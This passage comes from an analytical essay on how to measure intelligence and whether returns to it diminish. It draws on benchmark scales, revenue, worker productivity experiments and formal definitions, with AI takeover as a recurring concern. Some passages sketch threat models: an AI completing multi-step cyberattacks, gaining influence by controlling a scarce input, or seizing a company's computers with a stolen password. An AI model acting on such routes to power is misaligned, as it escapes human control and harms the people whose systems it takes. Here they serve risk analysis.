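| 2.5% | 21.7 | 44.5% |
| 1.25% | 26.2 | 66.9% |

The failure rate halves with each row. Going from 5% to 2.5% adds slightly fewer steps than going from 10% to 5%, so returns measured in steps have begun to diminish. But the same change adds 25 percentage points to the share of attacks completed, compared with 16 for the previous halving, so returns measured in completed attacks are still increasing. As in the earlier example of 100 correct decisions in a row, most of the benefit comes from the later improvements in reliability.

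An attacker who needs the last step gains little from completing 15 of 32 steps, although even a partial attack could reveal useful passwords. A defender has more reason to watch the average number of steps completed, because it rises well before complete attacks become common. Real steps also vary in difficulty, so a model that always gets stuck at step 20 would complete no attacks until it learned to get past that step, and then might suddenly complete many.

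### Rating the tasks

Another approach is to rate the demands of each task and then test which demands a system can meet. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge and understanding other minds. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit, although the written descriptions stop at "5 or above". A language model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks.

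For instance, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues plot a system's success against the level of demand to get an ability score on each of the 18 scales. The score doesn't depend on which other systems they test, whereas a model's ECI can shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

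They also separate the difficulty of a task from its size. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more skill at arithmetic. METR's horizon combines difficulty and size, since a ten-hour task may require one difficult idea or a long series of routine steps. We would need to separate them to know whether AI is becoming more intelligent or only more reliable.

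A zero that means "none" and an open upper end are features of a ratio scale. But level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2 only if the levels are equally spaced, and written descriptions with a few examples don't establish that. The predictions often don't require equal spacing. In one of Zhou and colleagues' illustrations, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the system's second ability is below the second demand. Stretching that scale would change both numbers but keep the ability below the demand, so the prediction would be the same.

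Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation relies on a theory of what capability is, usually without stating it. Averaging the results treats all questions as equally informative. Under item response theory, two models with the same percentage of right answers can get different ability scores, depending on which questions they got wrong. Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the same benchmark results and got systematically different interpretations. They don't think any theory is strictly better than the others.

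Some of these theories describe capability as a set of separate skills instead of a position on a line. A question such as "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction. A system that learns addition first can't answer it until it also learns subtraction, so the second skill brings the whole gain. If either of two skills is enough to solve a question, the first one learned brings the whole gain and the second brings none. If each skill counted as one unit of intelligence, returns would therefore increase on questions that need both skills and diminish on questions that need only one.

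## Revenue and economic output as the measure

A dollar is a better-defined unit than an ECI point. Revenue is on a ratio scale, and adding two sales together requires no statistical model. Using revenue therefore gives the outcome a clear scale, but it doesn't give one to intelligence. It also complicates the analysis, because earning money usually takes machinery, staff, permits and customers as well as intelligence, and any of these can run short.

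In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats intelligence as one of several inputs to production, as economists treat labour, land and capital. An air force needs both planes and pilots, he writes, and hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). He asks which inputs run short when intelligence is plentiful. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on the essay, summarises the five constraints he lists: experiments take real time, some problems need data that nobody can produce quickly, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits.

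### When another input runs short

Suppose that developing a drug takes four years of thinking and then six years of experiments. A research group that thinks *x* times as fast needs

*T* = 4/*x* + 6 years.

The table gives the total time for this group, for one with a faster laboratory, and for one whose better thinking also shortens the experiments.

| Speed of thought | Experiments take 6 years | Experiments take 3 years | Experiments take 6/√*x* years |
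|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 6.04 | 3.04 | 0.64 |

When the experiments take six years, doubling the speed of thought saves two years and doubling it again saves one more, but the total can't fall below six years however fast the group thinks. Thinking ten times as fast makes the group 1.6 times as productive. In the faster laboratory, the same change makes the same thinkers 2.1 times as productive. The return to intelligence therefore depends on the whole system, and a figure measured in one laboratory may not hold in another.

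In the last column, better thinking also reduces the time spent on experiments. A cleverer group might do this by choosing more informative experiments or running several at once. If each fourfold increase in thinking speed halves that time, output no longer has a ceiling. Returns still diminish, since each equal increase in speed adds less output than the one before.

Thinking speed has units, but it is only one part of intelligence. If we scored the groups differently, the six-year limit would stay the same and only the pace at which they approach it would change. Amodei's main claim is about limits of this kind. According to a footnote quoted in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly while other factors eventually limit its effect. That claim doesn't depend on the scale for intelligence, unlike his phrase "decreasing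 marginal returns to intelligence".

Amodei expects the other inputs to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but over time he expects intelligence to make it possible to work around them, except where physical laws forbid it. A commenter in the forum discussion goes further and doubts that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be worked around.

An agent can also buy the other inputs it needs. Suppose output is *Y* = √(*xL*), where *x* is intelligence and *L* is laboratory equipment. If equipment is fixed, quadrupling intelligence only doubles output. But if the agent spends a constant share of its income on equipment, so that in the long run *L* = *kY*, then *Y* = √(*xkY*). This simplifies to *Y* = *kx*, so quadrupling intelligence quadruples output.

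With equipment held fixed, as in the definition at the start, returns to intelligence diminish. The long-run curve may matter more for takeover, because an AI system wouldn't be limited to the resources it began with. That curve depends on how quickly the system could acquire the scarce input and whether anyone would stop it.

### Implementation as the constraint

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that a lack of intelligence isn't the binding constraint on economic growth, the one that has to ease before growth can speed up. He is responding to some people in the AI industry who expect superintelligent systems to raise growth to 10 or even 20% a year. Fukuyama thinks machines can't supply most of the scarce inputs. A smart machine may design a better product, but somebody has to make it, and makers of physical products learn by building things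 that fail.

Fukuyama's best example is water. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that AI could soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama answers that we already know what a good municipal water system looks like. But residents don't want to pay higher prices, unionised workers fear automation, shopkeepers object to torn-up streets, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he writes, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

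If something other than intelligence is literally the binding constraint, the return to intelligence is zero on any scale. Fukuyama can't mean this for the whole economy, since he also expects AI to bring huge productivity gains. The water example doesn't quite fit either, because a finance minister can change his mind, whereas no one's skill removes the time concrete takes to set. Every city with clean water once lacked it, and somebody had to win over or defeat people with objections like these. That takes bargaining, planning and persuasion, and people differ a great deal in how good they are at them. Nobody has tested whether a much more capable AI system would succeed where politicians fail. The persuasion experiments measured opinions and small donations, which are very different from a deal between a union and a city government.

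The water gangs also show that a bottleneck can be an opportunity for anyone who wants power. They profit because water is scarce, and would lose their business if a reform ended the scarcity. An agent that gained control of a scarce input could likewise have great influence, even in an economy that hardly grew.

### Compute and the speed of work

Experiments with professionals show how much a better model helps when a person remains in charge. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) assigned 300 translators to use one of 13 language models or to work without AI. They earned a bonus for each translation that experts graded at least 6 out of 7. With each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators took 12.3% less time per task, received slightly better grades and earned 16.1% more per minute. Those who had been slower than the median on a test without AI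 saved 21.1% of their time with each tenfold increase, while the faster ones saved 4.9%.

Even when a study records time and real wages, the shape of the curve depends on the measure it reports. Merali's fitted line takes about 51 seconds off each task for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a task takes 400 seconds and each tenfold increase removes exactly 50. The time per task falls to 350, 300 and 250 seconds, while the number of tasks per hour rises from 9 to 10.3, 12 and 14.4. Each tenfold increase therefore gives constant returns in time saved per task, which matters to a translator with a fixed workload, but increasing returns in tasks per hour, which matters to one who wants to translate as much as possible.

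*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a second paper with the same main title, repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Access to any AI model raised their earnings, including bonuses, from $0.73 to $1.79 a minute. Using a model released a year later cut the time per task by about 8%. Ten times the training compute cut it by about 6%, but the effect of compute alone is quite uncertain, because a reduction that large would arise by chance roughly 31% of the time even if compute made no difference.

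The clearest bottleneck in the experiment was the person using the AI. On analytical and writing tasks, experts gave the work of people without AI an average grade of 3.52 out of 7. When the models worked alone, each tenfold increase in compute added about half a grade, and the best models scored above 6. But people working with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, because they improved weak models' drafts and made strong models' drafts worse. Someone who measured only the assisted workers would have found that better models didn't improve quality, even though an employer could have got better work by submitting a strong model's draft unchanged. The tasks took less than an hour and the models had few tools, so people might contribute more on longer projects.

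Merali also projects a productivity gain of about 20% for the whole US economy over the coming decade. This is the product of the share of tasks open to AI assistance (19.9%), the labour share (57%), and the average increase in assisted workers' output over the decade (175%), which assumes that the yearly trend continues. The calculation values the extra work at today's prices, however much of it there is.

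If the economy instead needed assisted and unassisted work in fixed proportions, like planes and pilots, extra assisted work would be worthless without more unassisted work. Firms would gain only by spending less on the assisted part, which is 11.3% of their costs (19.9% of 57%). Its cost would fall to 1/2.75 of what it was, total costs would fall by 7.2%, and productivity would rise by 7.8%. Even if AI did the assisted part for free, productivity would rise by only 12.8%. We can't tell from the experiment which assumption is closer to the truth, because it tested individual workers.

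The choice of zero for a productivity measure can matter as much as the choice of unit. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, likes to use "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In surveys of Anthropic staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The group expects uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no speedup, to grow exponentially. That quantity rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and at that rate uplift would go from 4 to 20 in about five months. Uplift itself rose 3.2-fold, so if it grows exponentially instead, reaching 20 would take almost ten months.

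Subtracting one is sensible, since an uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, but two surveys can't show which quantity will grow steadily. The surveys are also weak evidence, because they covered different groups of employees and the AI Futures Project thinks staff probably overestimate their speed-up. One of its forecasters assumes slower growth than the surveys suggest, partly in deference to other researchers whose impression is that uplift is rising more slowly.

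### Tests on paid work

Another approach tests whether a client would accept work that an AI did alone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The index has 240 projects, worth over $140,000 in total, which took people an average of 29 hours each, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site.

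The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% on 10 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the latest score, and the next best system, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%. The rise since July is almost twice the previous rise in percentage points but about a third smaller in log odds, though it took less than half the time. The Center for AI Safety says that the score doubles every three months. That can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

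Some of the earlier increase came from other resources. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving the systems better tools and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. It also gave Claude Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for most other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The comparison shows the combined effect of more money and newer technology, which is useful for an employer to know, but it doesn't isolate the return to intelligence.

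The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, whereas people had scored it at 6.3%. A company could have used the ranking to choose between models, but the scores would have badly misled an economist estimating how much freelance work AI could do.

Longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. The AI systems failed at some projects that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and took only minutes on others that take people hours. METR's time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder, so it fits this work poorly, and we can't use it to convert ECI points into freelance earnings.

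Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that are more useful in practice to score higher on such tests. But they warn that a high score doesn't imply that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. Projects in the Remote Labor Index, for example, come with a brief and all the necessary files, whereas a freelancer may spend much of the week finding clients and working out what they want.

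Tests of paid work don't always score models in units of work, either. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* rates Claude Opus 5 at 1861 Elo on a version of GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks, and puts Claude Fable 5 more than 100 points lower. By the usual Elo formula, a 100-point lead means that graders prefer the higher-rated model's work about 64% of the time. That preference doesn't show whether either model's work is good enough to sell.

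Whether an improvement makes a technology useful enough to adopt can matter more than the size of the improvement. Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that a technology typically adds little to productivity in a given use until adopting it makes economic sense, then raises productivity rapidly, and then adds little more. He cites research on electrification and computerised machines. If AI follows the same pattern, steady progress on any capability scale would produce a series of jumps in productivity, and the path of total output would depend on how many uses have thresholds close together on that scale.

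AI may also pass the threshold at only one stage of the work. Suppose that writing code takes half the time needed to release a piece of software. If AI lets programmers write code three times as fast, but testing, review and deciding what to build take as long as before, they can release only 50% more software, and those other stages now take up three quarters of their time. Downloads might not rise at all if users have no more time for new software. Coding speed, releases and downloads all have a true zero, but an estimate of how much AI had achieved would depend heavily on which one was measured.

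### Revenue and the capabilities index

Revenue measures only what customers are willing to pay for. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The table starts from a hypothetical developer with $1 billion in revenue and combines this finding with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every 5-point rise.

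| ECI | Time horizon | Revenue | Added revenue per ECI point | Added revenue per hour of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 hour | $1 billion | – | – |
| 145 | 8 hours | $10 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 160 | 64 hours | $100 billion | $6 billion | $1.6 billion |

Revenue is exponential in ECI, so returns look explosive. Against the time horizon, they are nearly constant. Fifteen points multiply the horizon by 8 and revenue by 10, so revenue is proportional to the horizon raised to the power

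log 10 / log 8 ≈ 1.1.

It is uncertain even whether returns per hour rise or fall slightly. If the horizon doubled every 4 points instead of every 5, the exponent would be about 0.89, so returns per hour would diminish.

A third curve plots revenue against training compute. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of ECI points if methods stay the same. If that number is below 15, revenue grows less than tenfold for ten times the compute, so returns to compute diminish. The same revenue figures for one developer can therefore show explosive returns in ECI points, roughly constant returns in hours and diminishing returns in compute.

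All three curves are trends over time, so they don't isolate the causal effect of greater intelligence. While models improved, companies also hired sales staff, built data centres and changed their prices, and customers learned how to use AI. The AI Futures Project notes that its method ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of computing power that serves customers. Causation also runs the other way, because revenue pays for the compute that makes the next model more capable.

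Factors other than intelligence can have a large effect on revenue, as the two largest developers show. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If each company's models improved at that pace, revenue grew tenfold for every 29 points at OpenAI and for every 15 points at Anthropic. This difference probably arose because Anthropic started from a much smaller base and found customers who were ready to pay, such as software companies, rather than because a point of intelligence is worth twice as much there.

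Revenue also depends on what competitors offer. A model that led the market in 2024 is as intelligent today as it was then, but its revenue would fall because few customers would pay its old price now that much better models are available. If every developer's models improved equally, none would gain customers from the others, though the market might grow.

To measure a causal return, a company could randomly assign customers a better or worse model at the same price and compare how much they use it. This would show the value of a better model to customers when competitors' models don't change. Merali's experiments use this design, but they measure the earnings of workers, not developers.

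### Scales anchored in earnings

The economists Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010) give children's test scores a meaningful unit by anchoring them in adult outcomes such as earnings or schooling, much as Bond and Lang did with years of education.

Suppose that children who scored 10, 20 and 30 on a test went on to earn €20,000, €30,000 and €50,000. The two steps are equal in test points, but the first is worth €10,000 in earnings and the second €20,000. The anchored scale replaces the scores with these earnings, so on that scale a school that moved a child from 20 to 30 achieved twice as much as one that moved a child from 10 to 20. If we care about earnings, this scale is a real improvement on the test scores. But returns in earnings are then constant by construction, as returns in education were on Bond and Lang's scale.

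Anyone who anchors a scale this way has to choose between earnings and their logarithm. If an extra €10,000 matters more to someone who is poor, it makes sense to use the logarithm, which counts equal percentage increases as equal steps. On that scale, the upper step in the example is only about a quarter larger than the lower one.

We could anchor a scale for AI systems in the same way. Revenue has grown exponentially with the ECI, by a factor of ten for every 15 points, so the ECI is already close to a scale anchored in the logarithm of revenue. This gives the spacing of the ECI some meaning outside the benchmarks. "Revenue is exponential in intelligence" would be true by definition on the anchored scale, but the scale could still help with other outcomes, for example by showing whether persuasion levels off as models become more valuable to customers. However, if revenue rises because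 of better marketing, the marketing would count as intelligence on this scale.

### What a dollar measures

The amount of AI work a dollar buys changes over time, so we have to adjust a developer's revenue for price changes to tell how much more work it sells. This is difficult because each new model does different things from the last. *The Price of Intelligence* compares two ways to make the adjustment, using the prices that companies charge per token. Following each model's own price from January 2025 to July 2026 gives a fall of 7% a year. Estimating what a fixed level of capability costs gives a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The estimates differ because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

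The larger figure requires a capability scale, and the spacing of that scale affects the result. Zhu, who wrote the paper, suspected that models had seen the answers to six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on his scale. Removing these six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it reduced the estimated price decline from 59% to 32% a year when he used his best estimate of each model's capability, and from 40% to 29% with the method he had chosen in advance. The second change could be due to chance.

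This uncertainty carries over to any estimate of output. If a developer's revenue triples in a year, it sells 4.4 times as much AI work at constant quality if prices fall by 32%, and 7.3 times as much if they fall by 59%. Even when we measure the outcome in dollars, we therefore still need a scale for intelligence to work out what the dollars bought.

In Zhu's main estimate, the whole fall in price per token happened in 2025, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. His estimates for the price per completed task, which is closer to what a customer wants to know, were all compatible with no change, partly because he had only one measurement, from the summer of 2026, of how many tokens each model uses on a task.

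Money is an even less reliable measure of power. Equal sums don't buy equal amounts of control: an investor who raises a stake in a company from 10% to 20% usually can't decide anything alone, while one who goes from 49% to 51% can often appoint the board. Money also gives power partly by letting its owner outbid others, so if every AI system's earnings doubled, none would gain an advantage over the rest in buying land or hiring lobbyists.

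Revenue figures also measure what the developer earns, while the takeover question is about what the AI itself could control. OpenAI's customers pay OpenAI, and its models have no claim to the money. An AI system could earn billions for its developer without controlling any of the money, and it could gain control of a company's computers without spending anything, by using a stolen password.

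## Definitions of intelligence that fix a scale

Temperature once lacked a well-defined scale, much as intelligence does now. Early thermometers contained different fluids, which don't expand at quite the same rate, so two good thermometers could differ on which temperature intervals were equal. Physicists solved this by defining temperature through the laws of thermodynamics, which fixed the intervals and the zero without relying on any particular fluid. A good enough definition of intelligence might likewise fix the intervals without relying on test scores or revenue.

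### Achieving goals in many environments

The most ambitious attempt is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They reduced a large collection of expert definitions to one, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or a job, or anything else that answers the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. An agent's score is

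*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

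Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity as the basis for the weights.

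Changing the reference machine changes the weights, which can reverse the order of two agents as well as change the distance between them. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A expects a reward of 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B expects 0.7 and 0.9. On a machine where the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game takes 6, A scores 0.103 and B scores 0.102. On a machine where the maze takes 6 bits and the card game takes 3, A scores 0.038 and B scores 0.123.

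Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference machine affects the score, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the effect can be very large if the choice is unrestricted. An agent that always presses the left button gets nearly the highest possible score if the reference machine gives almost all the weight to a world that rewards only agents that have never pressed anything else. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on the original machine, can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

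*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if we require a natural reference machine, for example one that some standard machine can imitate with a short program, we still have to choose the standard machine.

The spacing of scores also depends on how outcomes are converted into rewards. Suppose three agents earn €10, €100 and €1,000 in an environment where €1,000 is the most anyone can earn. If reward is proportional to money, they get 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the second step is ten times as large as the first. If reward follows the logarithm of money, they can get 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the steps are equal. Legg and Hutter's sum includes both versions as separate environments, so the spacing depends partly on which version has the shorter description on the reference machine.

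Because total reward can't exceed 1, no agent can score above 1. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter considers whether this limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible. If a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily to a maximum of 1, its intelligence measured by 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity, much as the time between failures does when a system becomes perfectly reliable. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because a program at 0.501 seems only a tiny bit better than one at 0.5, but this is an intuition about how scores should be spaced, and the formula provides no way to confirm it.

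He also notes that a limit on the score needn't limit power. In a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny lead might decide who survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race. He doubts that people are already close to the maximum but can't rule it out. Nobody can settle this by calculating a human's score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) could only approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

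### When intelligence means power

In May 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said that someone had asked him what intelligence was, and he had answered that it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

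If intelligence is measured by power, its returns in power are constant by definition, just as its returns in earnings are constant on a scale based on earnings. It is also trivially true that a superintelligent AI system would be powerful. The remaining dispute is whether anyone could build a system that is superintelligent in this sense.

Legg and Hutter's version avoids part of the objection. Every agent in their sum faces the same environments from the same starting point, so a president's army counts as part of the environment. They also measure expected reward rather than the result on one occasion. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and gives you each one if you say yes, but unknown to you, he will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given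 what anyone could know. A political career is also a single occasion, and luck plays a large part in how it turns out.

Avoiding the circularity has a drawback, though. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A description of our world, with its governments and police forces, would presumably be far longer than 100 bits. The highest possible reward in any single environment that complex would add less than one part in 10<sup>30</sup> to the score. So an agent's score could rise a lot without the agent getting any better at gaining power in our world, and it could become very good at gaining that power with almost no change in its score.

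Patel also considers a narrower definition of intelligence, as skill with abstract concepts. The most powerful people don't have the most of this skill, and he suspects that extreme power may be less correlated with it than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. Intelligence could still be a strong input to power even though the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because power also takes ambition and charisma, and the person with the best combination may not rank first in any one of them.

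He also argues that returns to intelligence can be low for an individual but high for a society. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. A single AI model running as thousands of copies might be more like the society than like Trevithick.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), by contrast, proposes a measure on which no single system can design a more intelligent one, roughly because the designer would know its creation's code and would also know that what the creation knows is true. The paper presents this as a reason for scepticism about an intelligence explosion, though it allows that systems working together might design a more intelligent one. But programmers routinely write chess programs that beat them, so the result depends on a sense of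 "more intelligent" that leaves out much of what people worry about.

### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky proposed a measure with an actual unit in *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 post. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences and find the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The agent's optimization power is

bits = −log<sub>2</sub>(share of outcomes at least as good).

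Suppose a robot sets ten on/off switches, and only one of the 1,024 combinations opens a safe. If the robot opens the safe, it has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If two combinations opened the safe, the target would be two in 1,024, or 9 bits.

The logarithm has a justification that doesn't depend on the results. If a robot opens two such safes, only about one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good on both, so the total is 20 bits. Achievements on independent tasks therefore add up, as lengths do when we lay planks end to end. Zero also has a meaning, because an agent gets 0 bits when every possible outcome would have been at least as good. The case for treating steps as equal is stronger for this scale than for any discussed so far.

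But the number of bits depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we list only two outcomes, "safe open" and "safe shut", opening the safe is worth 1 bit instead of 10. With infinitely many outcomes, we can't count them, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains that we need a default probability distribution instead, such as the one we would get if the agent did nothing. Someone has to choose that distribution, and the choice largely determines what kind of returns we find.

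In the table below, an agent picks one of 1,024 prizes in each of two contests. In the first contest, the prizes are worth €1, €2, €3 and so on up to €1,024. In the second, the best prize is worth €1,024, the second best half as much, the third best a third as much, and so on.

| Bits | Share of prizes at least as good | Evenly spaced prizes | Steeply falling prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | €513 | €2 |
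| 2 | 1/4 | €769 | €4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | €897 | €8 |
| 9 | 1/512 | €1,023 | €512 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | €1,024 | €1,024 |

Returns to optimization power diminish sharply in the first contest and rise steeply in the second. We can't learn anything about the agents from either curve, because each shows only how many prizes there are of each size. IQ works the same way, except that it ranks people rather than outcomes. Without the logarithm, the agents would score 2, 4, 8, 512 and 1,024, and each point would be worth exactly €1 in the second contest. We could learn something about returns from bits only if we measured bits on one set of tasks and used them to predict success on another.

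A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky's next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, not as raw bits. This again requires a common unit, now for resources, since the agent may have spent money, time and electricity. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* adds that whether something counts as a resource depends on what the agent ultimately wants.

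The ratio can also change with how long an agent works. An agent that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best typically gets about 10 bits from 1,000 tries and about 20 bits from a million. Its bits per try fall from about 0.01 to 0.00002, so by this measure it is 500 times less intelligent when it works longer, even though its method is the same.

### Efficiency and its limit

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into skill. In March 2026 he called it a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit, and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder. He said that smart people aren't quite at the limit but that further improvement would be marginal. He expects machines to also have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he counts these as separate from intelligence and thinks people can get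 most of the benefit from tools.

A learner's skill depends on both how much experience it has and how efficiently it uses that experience. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that needed 45,000 years of game time to learn the video game Dota 2. Professionals need less than ten years. The program was therefore thousands of times less efficient, but it still beat human players at first. They overtook it after a few days of practice.

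If a perfect learner would need 100 hours of experience to acquire some skill and a person needs 125, the person is 80% efficient, and no learner can exceed 100%. A machine that is only 50% efficient needs 200 hours of experience, but if it runs as 1,000 copies that pool what they learn, it acquires the skill in 12 minutes. The limit on efficiency therefore hardly constrains what the machine can achieve.

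Chollet has a strong reply, which is that copies and speed are other resources and have to stay the same when we measure returns to intelligence. If people really are 80% efficient, perfect intelligence with the same experience would be worth no more than giving a person 25% more experience. For example, someone with 25 years in politics usually has little advantage over someone with 20. This argument doesn't need a unit of intelligence, because it converts a gain in intelligence into hours of experience. It is the most precise of the arguments for diminishing returns considered here.

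The argument depends on the 80% figure, which is invented. Nobody has measured how close people are to the limit, and Chollet's tests weren't built to do so. In a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Chollet describes ARC-AGI-1, his first test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, as the most basic assessment possible. He writes that passing it shows a system has some ability to adapt but gives little indication of how much.

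It isn't even clear that there is a single limit. For pure prediction, Solomonoff induction is a respectable candidate. This ideal method considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. Leike and Hutter explain that if a fixed program generates a series of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the program's length. Changing the reference machine, on which the programs run, changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but that constant can be large compared with the handful of examples from which a child learns a word. A learner that starts with the right assumptions will beat one that starts with none, and which assumptions are right depends on the problems it will face. Even the guarantee about errors no longer holds when the learner has to act as well as predict.

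Towell makes a similar objection in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Evolution fitted human minds to the problems our ancestors met, so people may be close to optimal on those problems and far from it on others. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from thousands of interacting parts that nobody could keep in mind at once. He argues that notebooks and databases store such information but don't let a person consider it all together. AlphaFold does suggest that good tools don't give people all the benefits of a large working memory. It isn't evidence that machines learn more from each example than people do, because it learned from a large number of known structures.

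Legg and Hutter would leave efficiency in the use of computing resources out of the definition of intelligence. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Whether the definition includes efficiency changes the answer about returns but not the forecast, because people would face the same AI system either way. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects, so even the small remaining gain in efficiency might matter in a close contest.

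### Whether intelligence has an order at all

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that systems can be ranked by intelligence, let alone placed on the kind of scale the definitions above try to provide. They define intelligence roughly as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they think the goals and environments are too numerous and varied to weigh against one another, so any formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56 will have an equally plausible rival that gives it a very different number.

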